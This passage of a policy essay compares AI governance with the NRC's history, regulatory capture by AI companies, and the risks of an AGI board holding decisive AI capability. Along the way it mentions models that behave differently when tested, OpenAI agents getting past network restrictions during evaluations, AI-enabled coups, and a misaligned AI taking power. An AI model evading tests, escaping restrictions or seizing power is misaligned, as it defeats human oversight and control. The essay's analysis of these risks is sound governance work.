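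Kemeny's commission, the main investigation of the Three Mile Island accident, concluded that the NRC needed clearer leadership and less insulation from the president. It recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator whom the president could dismiss at will. A separate inquiry, which the NRC commissioned from the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, also favored a single administrator. President Carter kept the five commissioners but gave the chair more authority over the staff and in emergencies.

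The NRC became much stricter. It stationed at least two inspectors at every plant, and it issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. Plant operators then made the opposite complaint, that the NRC was too strict. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders et al., 2026) describes a 1994 study by the consultants Towers Perrin, which found that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required. In the study's survey, 41 percent of plant employees reported retribution for resisting the NRC's requests. Utilities had paid for the study, but the NRC's inspector general supported part of it a year later, finding that inspectors had no clear idea how to focus on the most important hazards.

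In 1997 Congress's auditors accused the NRC of being too lenient because it had let some plants leave safety problems uncorrected. The agency could have been both too strict and too lenient, since an inspector can pursue minor paperwork violations and still miss a serious danger. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third unless it based its oversight on risk. By 2000 the NRC had a new system that graded problems by their importance to safety, and both the industry and a prominent former critic praised it. The chair had told Domenici that this work was already under way, so his threat may only have sped it up. Even so, a legislator had pushed an insulated agency toward reform without dismissing anyone.

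### Why so few reactors were built

The NRC's critics often blame it for the collapse in reactor construction. The two units at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania seem to support them. The first took six years to get from its construction permit to its operating license, in 1976. The second took thirteen years, from 1974 to 1987, and during that time the NRC tightened its rules in response to Three Mile Island.

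Demand for new reactors had weakened before the NRC could have had much effect. Marcus Rowden, a former NRC chairman, wrote that applications for new plants had been falling since 1973, before the agency existed. Utilities stopped ordering reactors after 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident. Electricity use was growing more slowly than they had expected, and labor and borrowing had become more expensive. The NRC was still approving plants that utilities had already started, and it granted more than 40 full-power licenses in the nine years after August 1980.

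Regulation and finance are hard to separate because each makes the other more expensive. If a utility has borrowed money to build a plant, a seven-year delay increases the debt by 23 percent at 3 percent interest, but by 95 percent at 10 percent interest, so a rule that a utility could have afforded in 1965 could ruin a project in 1981. Utilities may also have chosen some of the delay themselves, since they had less reason to hurry when demand was weak.

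The 2000s provide a cleaner test. The NRC's budget grew from $669 million in 2005 to more than $1 billion in 2010 as it prepared for new business, and utilities applied to build 28 reactors. A recession and cheap shale gas followed, and only two of the reactors were finished, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The NRC did slow those two down. It had introduced a combined license to spare builders a second approval after construction, but Vogtle's builders needed 180 small design changes, and each had to go through the amendment process. Longstreth and colleagues conclude that the wider revival failed before anyone had fully tested the NRC's rules.

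Existing plants did well under strict oversight. They ran just over 60 percent of the time in the 1980s and more than 90 percent by 2000, so the same reactors produced about half again as much electricity. This counts against the claim that a demanding regulator must cripple an industry, though it doesn't prove that the NRC helped.

### The safety goals of 1986

After Three Mile Island, the NRC had to explain how safe a reactor needed to be. It held public workshops in 1981, published draft goals in 1982, tried them out and adopted a final policy in August 1986. The policy states that people living near a plant should bear no significant additional risk, and that nuclear power should be at least about as safe as other practical ways of making electricity.

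The NRC then put numbers on these goals. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of being killed quickly by a reactor accident should be no more than a thousandth of the risk from all other accidents. Other accidents killed roughly 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, so the limit was about 1 in 2 million. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than a thousandth of the risk from other causes. The NRC later adopted a working limit of one case of severe core damage in 10,000 years of reactor operation. With 100 reactors, that would allow about one such accident a century.

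Citizens could argue with figures like these even if they knew nothing about reactors. They could say that one damaged core a century was too many, or ask what the limit cost if they thought it too expensive. But the commissioners, not Congress, chose the numbers. The goals guided the agency's rules but were not a condition of each plant's license, and nobody could measure such small risks directly. Congress's auditors had warned against relying mainly on risk estimates when data were so limited.

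AI has no comparable standard. California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines a catastrophic risk by the harm a single incident could cause, including more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It doesn't set a limit on how likely such an incident is allowed to be. AI companies' safety policies mostly set thresholds for capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon.

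Congress couldn't copy the NRC's formula unchanged, because a limit on each person's risk doesn't distinguish many small accidents from one enormous one. If AI gave every American a 1 in 2 million chance of dying each year, that could mean about 170 separate deaths a year, or a 1 in 2 million chance each year of killing all 340 million Americans at once. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, but many people would consider the second much worse. An AI standard would need a separate limit for catastrophes. It would also need some way to count people in other countries.

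### What changed between 2024 and 2026

Congress started the latest changes with the ADVANCE Act, which passed in 2024 with overwhelming support from both parties. The act lowered fees for developers of advanced reactors and required a new mission statement under which the NRC would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. The statement that the NRC adopted in January 2025 commits it to "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. An NRC speaker once said that promoting the technology "would be improper for us". The new mission stops short of promotion, but it is closer to the AEC's than the old one was.

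President Trump went much further in an executive order of 23 May 2025, in which he accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development" and of trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks". He ordered the agency to complete a wholesale revision of its rules within 18 months, to set fixed deadlines for licensing, and to cut staff outside reactor licensing. An earlier order, which required independent agencies to submit major rules to the White House for review, increased presidential control but reduced the public's say in rulemaking. Longstreth and colleagues report that it stopped the NRC from sharing early drafts with the public, which now has only 30 days to comment on a proposed rule.

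In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democrat who had chaired the NRC until January. No president had ever dismissed a commissioner, and Hanson said the firing was without cause and contrary to law. Another member resigned in July, leaving three commissioners, the minimum needed to act. More than 500 of about 2,800 employees left during the year, including the general counsel and many senior technical experts.

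The commission had five members again by December. Its new chairman, Ho Nieh, promised that the NRC "will not be an impediment to nuclear deployment". In March 2026 it finished a new licensing route for advanced reactors 21 months before the legal deadline. In July it proposed replacing the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" with a graded approach for doses below the legal limits.

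Most of this happened before Trump v. Slaughter. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) interprets the ruling as covering the NRC, and leaves open whether Congress can still require party balance. Hanson had lost his job a year earlier, and the NRC had been growing less stable for longer than that. Geiger counts only three commissioners who resigned early between 1977 and 2010, but eight of the ten who have left since then did so before their terms ended. The ruling's main effect so far may be that commissioners know they have little chance of winning in court if they resist.

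Three rules followed in the autumn of 2026:

- Companies can use test data from reactors built under Energy Department or military programs, though they must still prove that the commercial version is safe, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).
- Most contested hearings should finish in about a year and the simplest in six months, as Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) explains. They will begin before the staff finish their technical review, so challengers may have to argue without seeing all of its findings.
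- The outside safety advisers will concentrate on new designs and important hazards, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). They would presumably still examine a reactor as unusual as Fermi 1.

Reviews have become faster. The NRC finished its technical review of TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming in 18 months, nine months early. But that review and a series of workshops on faster licensing both began in 2024, before the president's order, so the order can't be the only cause. It is too soon to know whether safety has suffered, because serious accidents are rare and most of the new reactors haven't been built yet. The ADVANCE Act shows that elected politicians could redirect the NRC while its members still had legal protection from dismissal.

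### How well the analogy fits AI

Engineers understand the physics of a chain reaction and know how often pumps and valves fail. If a pump and its backup each fail once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, both should fail together once in 10,000 attempts. AI developers have no such failure rates for a model's behavior, and a model that can detect when it is being tested may behave differently in use.

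Reactors have also surprised their regulators, so they differ less from AI in this respect than they seem to. In 1975 a technician looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The fire nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment, including the backups. The accident at Three Mile Island began with a small valve, but regulators had worried mostly about large pipes breaking. An AI regulator would have even more reason to collect reports of near misses, and to doubt that several safeguards are independent if they all rely on similar models.

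A reactor also stays in one place, so inspectors can work there every day and the NRC can require evacuation plans for everyone within ten miles. The planning requirement gave local politicians some power. New York refused to help plan for an emergency at the Shoreham plant on Long Island, which never went into commercial operation. If a company publishes a model's weights, regulators have no site to inspect and cannot recall the copies. A model that runs only in the company's own data centers is more like a reactor, because a regulator can order the company to switch it off. But the people at risk may live anywhere, so local hearings would leave most of them out.

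AI changes much faster than reactor design. Congress ordered a new licensing route for advanced reactors in a law that took effect in 2019, and the NRC did not finish it until 2026. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 within about five months, so even a six-month hearing could end after the model under review had been replaced. The AEC of the 1950s is a closer parallel than today's NRC. It had little experience with commercial reactors, judged each application separately and let companies start building before it had settled every safety question. Those methods suited a new technology, but they also let the AEC approve Fermi 1 over its advisers' doubts.

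The NRC oversees more than 90 reactors owned by many companies, so a fault at one plant can serve as a warning to the others. It can also close a plant without threatening nuclear power as a whole. An AI regulator would oversee only a few leading developers, which would make inspection easier but give it fewer cases to learn from. Halting one company's model might remove a large share of the country's most capable AI, so officials would face more pressure to approve the model.

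Congress decided in 1974 that the agency responsible for nuclear safety shouldn't also have to promote the industry. This is the best lesson for AI, and it applies even if reactors and AI models have nothing technical in common. By this standard the Commerce Department is poorly suited to test models, because it also works to increase American exports. Congress can still separate the two jobs after Slaughter, although one president would now control both agencies. That makes it more important for the law to set a public limit on risk and to require the regulator to publish its outside advisers' doubts, because the AEC kept such doubts from Congress.

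The case for giving an AGI board the NRC's for-cause protection is weaker. Kemeny's commission wanted to drop that protection after the accident, and the protection didn't stop Hanson from being fired even before the Supreme Court ruled against it. The NRC's safety record may owe more to its inspectors, technical staff and published standards, which an AI regulator would need whether or not the president could fire its leaders.

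## Capture by the AI companies

In the 1990s critics accused the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of being too hard on the nuclear industry, and a few years later of being too soft on it. Accusations about AI policy conflict in a similar way. David Sacks said in October 2025 that Anthropic was spreading fear to win rules that would hurt smaller companies, while many supporters of regulation think the industry uses its money to keep rules weak. It is hard to judge either accusation without some idea of what evidence would prove it.

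Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a demanding standard. They define capture as the repeated diversion of regulation from the public interest toward the regulated industry's interests, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges it should do three things:

- Say what the public interest is, in terms that someone else could show to be wrong.
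- Show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry.
- Show that the industry deliberately did something that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

A company's motive isn't enough, and neither is the fact that it profits from a rule.

Much of the well-known evidence fails this test. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. The older such a commission gets, he wrote, the more it will take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured the first modern independent commission. Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one observer with a stake in the matter predicted.

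They also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. If capture is weak, the public is still better off with the regulator than without it. If it is strong, the public would do better with no regulator or a completely new one. Capture of an AGI board could fairly easily become strong, because the board's approval might persuade hospitals and power companies to rely on a dangerous model they would otherwise have avoided.

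### What studies of AI policy have found

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews conducted in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. None of them worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy such as lobbying in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in 9. Only four experts named donations and gifts as important at the time.

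Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy. Most feared weak regulation or none, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. Older theories of capture were mainly about companies that want strict rules to keep competitors out. Only three interviewees discussed that possibility for AI, and one said it "just simply doesn't apply" when training a model costs a billion dollars.

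The sample was small and not random, and the list may have prompted some answers. There was also little AI regulation to capture in early 2024.

Two years later, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) published a larger count in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*. They found 249 instances of 27 types of tactic in 100 news articles. The articles covered the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and three international AI summits, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. The most common tactics included promoting the idea that regulation stifles innovation, and breaking or stretching existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy. Many of these instances would fail Carpenter and Moss's test, because a company can break a law without capturing the people who enforce it. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure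 how much capture occurs.

### Concentrated benefits

The economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation of capture in 1971. Suppose a rule costs 200 million adults $5 each and gives five companies $200 million each. Hardly any adult will spend a day fighting over $5, but each company can spend millions lobbying for the rule and still profit. Stigler's argument fits AI imperfectly, because a catastrophe would harm each person far more than losing $5. But one person's efforts are so unlikely to change the outcome that most people will still leave the work to others.

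AI companies already spend millions of dollars lobbying the government. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent $1.6 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI $1 million, both records for the companies. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

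Election spending is much larger. AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections. Stan (2026) writes in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the super PACs backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz aim to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push them.

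The clearest target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI bill and who lost his race for Congress in June. The two main networks of AI super PACs spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose him, according to The Intercept's figures in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

This spending is good evidence of intent and action, the third part of Carpenter and Moss's test. It doesn't show that policy changed, and the midterms suggest that the money had limits. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November. Public First, one of the two main networks, celebrated the result as "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", so AI money was not all on one side. Lobbying has limits too. Anthropic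 spent nearly $2 million on it in the second quarter of 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026), and in the same quarter the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw its newest models.

However, a count of the industry's victories would miss some of the money's effects. For example, a legislator who saw what happened to Bores may quietly drop a bill.

### Control of information

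A company can also influence a regulator by knowing things that the regulator doesn't. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modeled this in 1991 with a legislature, an agency and a company. The company has a secret that would cost it money if the legislature learned it. The agency sometimes finds proof and can report it or keep quiet. The company will pay the agency up to the value of the secret to keep quiet, so the legislature has to make reporting the better option for the agency.

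Suppose an official finds that a model can help people make a bioweapon, and withdrawing it would cost the company $100 million. The company can't legally hand over cash, but it can hint at a well-paid job. Assume this is so indirect that it costs the company $5 to give the official $1 of value. The official could then gain up to $20 million by keeping quiet, and no government will pay a bonus that large for honesty. A second team of testers is more practical. If that team has a 90 percent chance of finding the same problem, the official's silence gives the company only a 10 percent chance of keeping its secret. That silence is then worth $10 million to the company, so the official could gain at most $2 million from it.

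The model assumes that the agency can find the secret, which is hard to take for granted in AI. Companies produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index. The US government's testing office first got access to unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, through voluntary agreements with the companies. Testers who depend on a company's goodwill have a reason not to embarrass it. Academics are in a similar position because few universities can afford the computing power to study the largest models. Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought this steered research toward questions that suit the companies.

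Companies could also overwhelm a regulator with technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, checked for this in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups did, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues conclude that the industry probably doesn't achieve information capture through public comments alone. But the study covers only written comments, not what companies told officials in private or left out, and one of Wei and colleagues' main findings is that companies withhold information about their models and training data.

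### Shared outlook and career moves

Officials may favor an industry because they have come to think like the people in it. Carpenter and Moss call this cultural capture and apply the same test to it, so it counts only if companies shaped the officials' outlook on purpose. That would be hard to show for AI, because if Congress appointed a board of AI experts, the members would probably start out more hopeful about the technology than the public is, as the Pew survey suggests, even if no company had influenced them.

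The experts also mostly work for the industry. About 70 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took industry jobs in 2022, up from 41 percent in 2011, according to the AI Index. Pay is one reason. Most career federal employees could earn no more than about $195,000 in 2025. That year, Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Few researchers get close to that much, but a government needs only a few dozen excellent testers, and companies want those people most. In a policy brief for Mila, a Canadian AI institute, von Knebel notes that borrowing staff from industry builds expertise but raises worries about a revolving door.

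People already move in both directions between AI companies and the government institutes that test AI models. Paul Christiano, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, in 2024. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, joined Anthropic in 2025. In Britain, Jade Leung left OpenAI and became chief technology officer of the government's AI institute. These moves probably made the institutes better at testing, and they don't prove capture. Christiano, for example, had warned publicly about AI catastrophe for years.

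A more troubling example is Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became an adviser to and shareholder in the AI company Mistral. According to Wei and colleagues, he then lobbied for a provision of the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements.

The hope of a job in industry can make officials lenient, but it may lead some to enforce rules aggressively to show their skill. One interviewee expected companies to compete to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules, which would reward officials for writing complicated rules, whether or not those rules were weak.

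### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Fees are another possible source of influence, and the best evidence about them comes from factory audits. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid the bill. The rules otherwise looked strict. Auditors needed scientific qualifications and new certification every two years, could audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and could be barred from auditing for a false report. But plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, which suggests that some auditors weren't taking them.

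Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. Their experiment included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, and they randomly chose half of the plants in each region for four changes:

- The plant had to accept an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of honest work.
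- An independent agency repeated a random 20 percent of the measurements without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

At the other plants, 29 percent of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more honest under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from better auditors. Plants under the new system then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants reduced it most.

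The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Other evidence from the study suggests that paying for accuracy helped.

The experiment supports charging AI companies for their own regulation, provided they can't choose who gets the money. Congress could put a levy on every developer of advanced models and let the board assign the testers. Repeating some of the tests would also work for narrow technical questions, but not for estimating a model's overall chance of causing a catastrophe. There are only a few leading AI developers, though, so even randomly assigned testers would keep meeting the same companies and might hope to work for them.

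### Does insulation reduce capture?

Insulating a board should make it harder for companies to capture it through politicians. If politicians can't dismiss the members or give them orders, donors have less to gain from buying influence with politicians. A company can legally spend millions to help elect a senator, but it would commit a crime if it gave a board member a new car in return for a vote. Stigler's own main examples, limits on truck weights and licenses for certain occupations, were mostly the work of state legislatures.

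The opposite argument is that elected politicians compete with the industry for influence, so a board insulated from them would hear only from the companies. Gilardi and Maggetti's remark that an agency can't serve two masters supports this view. Carpenter and Moss think that rules often corrode inside an agency because it has grown more independent of the legislature. Voters can punish legislators who openly repeal a safety law, but they may never notice when officials stop enforcing it.

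Insulated agencies have a mixed record on capture. The Civil Aeronautics Board, whose members could be removed only for cause, let no new airline onto the main interstate routes between 1938 and 1978. Carpenter and Moss think the board is probably the closest American case to proven capture, though they find it hard to prove that the airlines caused its policy. Elected politicians ended the policy, first with Senate hearings and then with a law that opened the market and led to the board's abolition.

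But the Minerals Management Service, the agency most often called captured after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, was not insulated. It belonged to the Interior Department, and the president could replace its leaders at any time. A chapter in Carpenter and Moss's book disputes that claim of capture too. These cases show that neither arrangement reliably prevents capture, but they can't show which is better, because the two agencies differed in much more than removal protection.

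Whether insulating the board reduces the company's influence depends partly on how often an honest president would notice that the board had been captured. Suppose a company has a 30 percent chance of capturing the board and, independently, a 20 percent chance of capturing the president. If the board is insulated, the company gets its way 30 percent of the time. If the president can overrule the board, the company gets its way whenever it has captured the president, and also when it has captured only the board and the president doesn't notice.

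| Share of a captured board's decisions that an honest president corrects | Company's chance of success without insulation | With insulation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42% | 30% |
| 50% | 32% | 30% |
| 90% | 22% | 30% |

With these numbers, insulation reduces capture unless an honest president would correct more than about 58 percent of a captured board's decisions. Most presidents would notice the release of a famous model, but few would notice that a board had dropped a difficult test. The company would, however, tell a president who was on its side about the test. Insulation therefore looks more useful for technical work than for the largest decisions.

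The calculation may overstate the benefit of insulation. A company that could no longer win by influencing the president would probably spend more effort on the board, which would raise the 30 percent. A captured president would still choose the board's members, and for-cause protection would then keep them in office.

### Capturing the president

Under *Slaughter*, Congress cannot insulate a federal board with executive power from the president's control, so capture of the president matters more than it used to. Birhane and colleagues list contributions to Donald Trump of $1 million each from Amazon, Google, Meta and Apple, and $250 million from Elon Musk to groups that supported Trump before the 2024 election. They also note that Trump's administration halted an inquiry into Meta's alleged misuse of financial data and issued an order against state AI laws.

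This is still not proof. Trump had promised voters lighter regulation, so the donors may have backed him because they already agreed with him. His administration also acted twice against one of the leading AI companies in 2026, which is hard to explain if the industry as a whole controls it. Favoritism toward particular companies, which worries Wilf-Townsend, seems a more likely danger. It could lead to what the economist Luigi Zingales calls a "Medici vicious circle", in which companies use their market power to gain political power and then use that to gain more market power.

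Groups other than AI companies would also try to influence a president or a board. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI threatens the income of doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies, all of whom could press a central regulator to restrict it. The resulting rules might look tough on the AI industry but still not serve the public.

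### Public testers and public advocates

Insulating the authority doesn't stop companies from controlling information, so Congress would need other remedies for that. The most direct is to give the government its own testers, enough computing power to run large tests, and a legal right to examine models before release. Wei and colleagues recommend building this kind of public expertise. It would cost a great deal, and Congress would probably have to exempt the testers from normal federal pay limits. The government should also use at least two teams that report separately, so that a company would gain less from one official's silence. Private testers could provide the second opinion, although *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which proposes a competitive market in private regulators, concedes that such regulators might collaborate with the companies that pay them.

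Limits on career moves are harder to design. Federal law already bars officials from decisions that affect their own shares, but it can't easily cover a job that nobody has offered yet. A five-year ban on working for AI companies would remove most of the temptation, but it would also deter many of the people a board most needs, unless the government paid them for part of that time. Rules that make officials disclose meetings with lobbyists have fewer drawbacks, but most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees doubted that transparency would be enough.

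A public advocate is an official who argues for people who have no lobbyist. Texas has one for insurance, the Office of Public Insurance Counsel, which represents consumers before the state's insurance regulator. A public advocate on AI issues could cross-examine a company's experts, commission tests and read secret evidence on the public's behalf. Congress could also let the advocate challenge approvals, which the company involved has no reason to appeal.

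The advocate would need a budget that the board couldn't cut and a clear idea of whom to represent. Patients waiting for a new drug and people afraid of a cyberattack are both part of the public, but they may want opposite decisions about the same model. Congress could limit the advocate to arguing that the board has broken the risk limit set in law, which would leave the choice between those groups to elected politicians.

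## When the board itself holds decisive AI capability

A licensing board, captured or not, can only allow or forbid activities. If it orders a company to halt a model and the company refuses, the board has to ask a court to enforce the order. A board that runs its own AI systems can act on its own. Its capability becomes decisive once those systems are strong enough to affect who governs, for example by breaking into other agencies' computers, tracking the board's critics or directing autonomous weapons.

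Suppose Congress abolishes an AI regulator and an operator of AI systems, and both refuse to disband. The regulator's orders have no effect once courts stop enforcing them and companies stop obeying them, but the operator still has AI systems that follow its instructions.

A regulator can gradually become an operator of AI models. If it tests advanced models, it may hold copies of them, and if it can take over a company's data center in an emergency, it could control the company's models within a day. Congress could require the regulator to use models only for tests, on computers cut off from outside networks. But isolation is hard to guarantee. In 2026, OpenAI's agents got past network restrictions during the company's own evaluations.

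*AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that if AI progress became fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government, and its governing board would by default have the last word on how its systems behave. Forethought calls this scenario speculative. A private company is the least likely to get that far, because its government can monitor it and seize it by force, a check that doesn't restrain a government's own project. Forethought still prefers a government project to a private one, because governments have more legitimacy and more practice at governing political power.

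After *Slaughter*, the president could probably fire the members of an American board that ran a state project, but the danger is that the dismissal would have no effect.

### How a board could escape its principals

Congress already struggles to supervise ordinary agencies. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes how agencies know far more than their overseers in Congress and mostly control the records that oversight depends on. An AI project would widen this gap, since even its operators may not understand what their systems are doing. OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorized traffic in May 2026 but didn't grasp its wider significance until an audit in July, as Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) recount in *Who Can Say No?* A board that didn't understand its own systems could mislead Congress without lying. Congressional staff could use AI to search the board's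 records for decisions that deserve attention, but only if the board handed them over.

Secrecy makes the gap harder to measure. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on it, but a state project could classify even those facts. To prevent this, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a rule that officials may classify the content of a decision record but never its existence.

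A board can also influence who replaces its members, even if the president nominates them and the Senate confirms them. Members can retire when a sympathetic president is in office and recommend insiders, who may be the only candidates with the right clearances and experience. In the extreme case, the board formally chooses its own successors, as OpenAI's nonprofit board did. An AGI board can also extend its influence beyond its members' terms by deciding what instructions and values its systems learn. A new majority would inherit those systems and might have to rely on them to explain how they work.

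A board could become indispensable without anyone planning it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that a government could lose power unintentionally by coming to depend on advanced AI for critical strategic operations. If the board's systems defended the power grid against cyberattacks, Congress could still vote to abolish the board, but legislators would know, without any threat from the board, that switching off the systems might leave hospitals without electricity.

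### When nobody is left to refuse

People who try to seize power illegally normally need soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could do the work of these helpers. A small group could then take power without persuading many others, especially if it alone had access to the best systems, or if the systems were loyal to particular people rather than to the law.

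People's reluctance to carry out illegal orders is a safeguard that few statutes mention. *Liberty by Design* points out that institutions often avoid illegal acts because employees might refuse or tell the public, and that most soldiers would not fire on civilians. In South Korea in 2024, some commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, and Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says their refusal probably prevented a greater catastrophe. An AGI board that had replaced its analysts and security staff with AI would face fewer such refusals.

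AI can weaken this safeguard before it replaces anyone. Rozenshtein imagined a president using it to check officials' work. *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (Nagawa, 2026) points out that leaders can also combine records once kept in separate systems to identify and punish officials they consider disloyal. Nagawa is writing about politicians, but the managers of an AGI project could watch their own staff the same way.

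Other researchers doubt that AI would so easily end rulers' dependence on other people. Jie Lian argues in the Journal of Democracy that "seeing is not enforcing", because rulers still rely on people to carry out coercion, and those people can shirk or defect. Gunitsky and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, add that a ruler who automates the state comes to depend on a few engineers whose work the ruler can't evaluate. These engineers could delay a warning or adjust what the ruler sees. Gunitsky and Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who eventually auctioned off the empire.

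This is a good objection to the idea that one person could soon rule alone, but it's less reassuring about an AGI board. The board would be much closer to the engineers than a president is, so the engineers' leverage over the state could become the board's. Gunitsky also assumes that AI systems will need people to maintain them for the foreseeable future, but mentions a prominent researcher who expects them to become fully autonomous soon.

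A reader of the report by Davidson and colleagues raised a different problem for the plotters. They would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them, with few people left to control those systems. That would make it easy for a misaligned AI, one with goals its operators didn't intend, to take power for itself. Careful plotters might hesitate, but if they went ahead, the public could end up under a ruler that nobody chose or could bargain with.

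### Hoover, Moses and the generals

J. Edgar Hoover ran what became the FBI from 1924 until his death in 1972, although his superiors could have dismissed him at any time. He kept files on politicians' private lives, and Richard Nixon, who considered removing him in 1971, worried aloud on the White House tapes that Hoover might bring him down too. Several presidents also had reasons to keep Hoover, because he was popular and supplied them with political intelligence. His career supports the claim that information can defeat a legal power of removal, but it also shows that those who hold such a power may prefer not to use it. In 1976 Congress limited directors to a single ten-year term, and presidents have since fired two of them.

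Robert Moses never won an election, but he shaped New York's roads, bridges and parks for four decades. Robert Caro's biography *The Power Broker* (1974) explains how. The law that created the Triborough Bridge Authority would have ended it once it had paid off its bonds. Moses drafted amendments that let it stay in existence by issuing new bonds. He also wrote the authority's powers into its contracts with bondholders, which the US Constitution stops states from impairing. Tolls gave him money that no legislature had to approve. Governor Nelson Rockefeller absorbed the authority into a larger agency in 1968, after the bondholders' trustee, a bank run by his brother, settled its lawsuit.

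Like the Triborough authority, a board selling AI services could fund itself and sign long contracts with hospitals and banks that made it hard to close. But the Triborough case doesn't show that a public body can defy the state by force. Moses relied on courts to uphold his contracts, and he left when the legal obstacles were removed.

Agencies can also gain independence by doing their jobs well. Daniel Carpenter's *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) compares the Post Office and the departments of Agriculture and the Interior between 1862 and 1928. Some officials in the Post Office and Agriculture won reputations for competence and built alliances with many groups, from farmers to moral reformers. Politicians then found it hard to refuse them, and the officials got programs that elected leaders had not originally wanted. The Interior Department had weaker networks and gained much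 less freedom. Elected leaders could still remove officials with strong reputations. President Taft fired Gifford Pinchot, the celebrated head of the Forest Service, in 1910, which contributed to a damaging split in Taft's party.

The agencies Carpenter describes are the most benign of these cases, because their supporters could abandon them. A board that is hard to overrule because the public has good reason to trust it poses little threat to democracy. But a board whose AI systems could persuade people individually might use them to create that trust, and its popularity would then not show that the trust was deserved.

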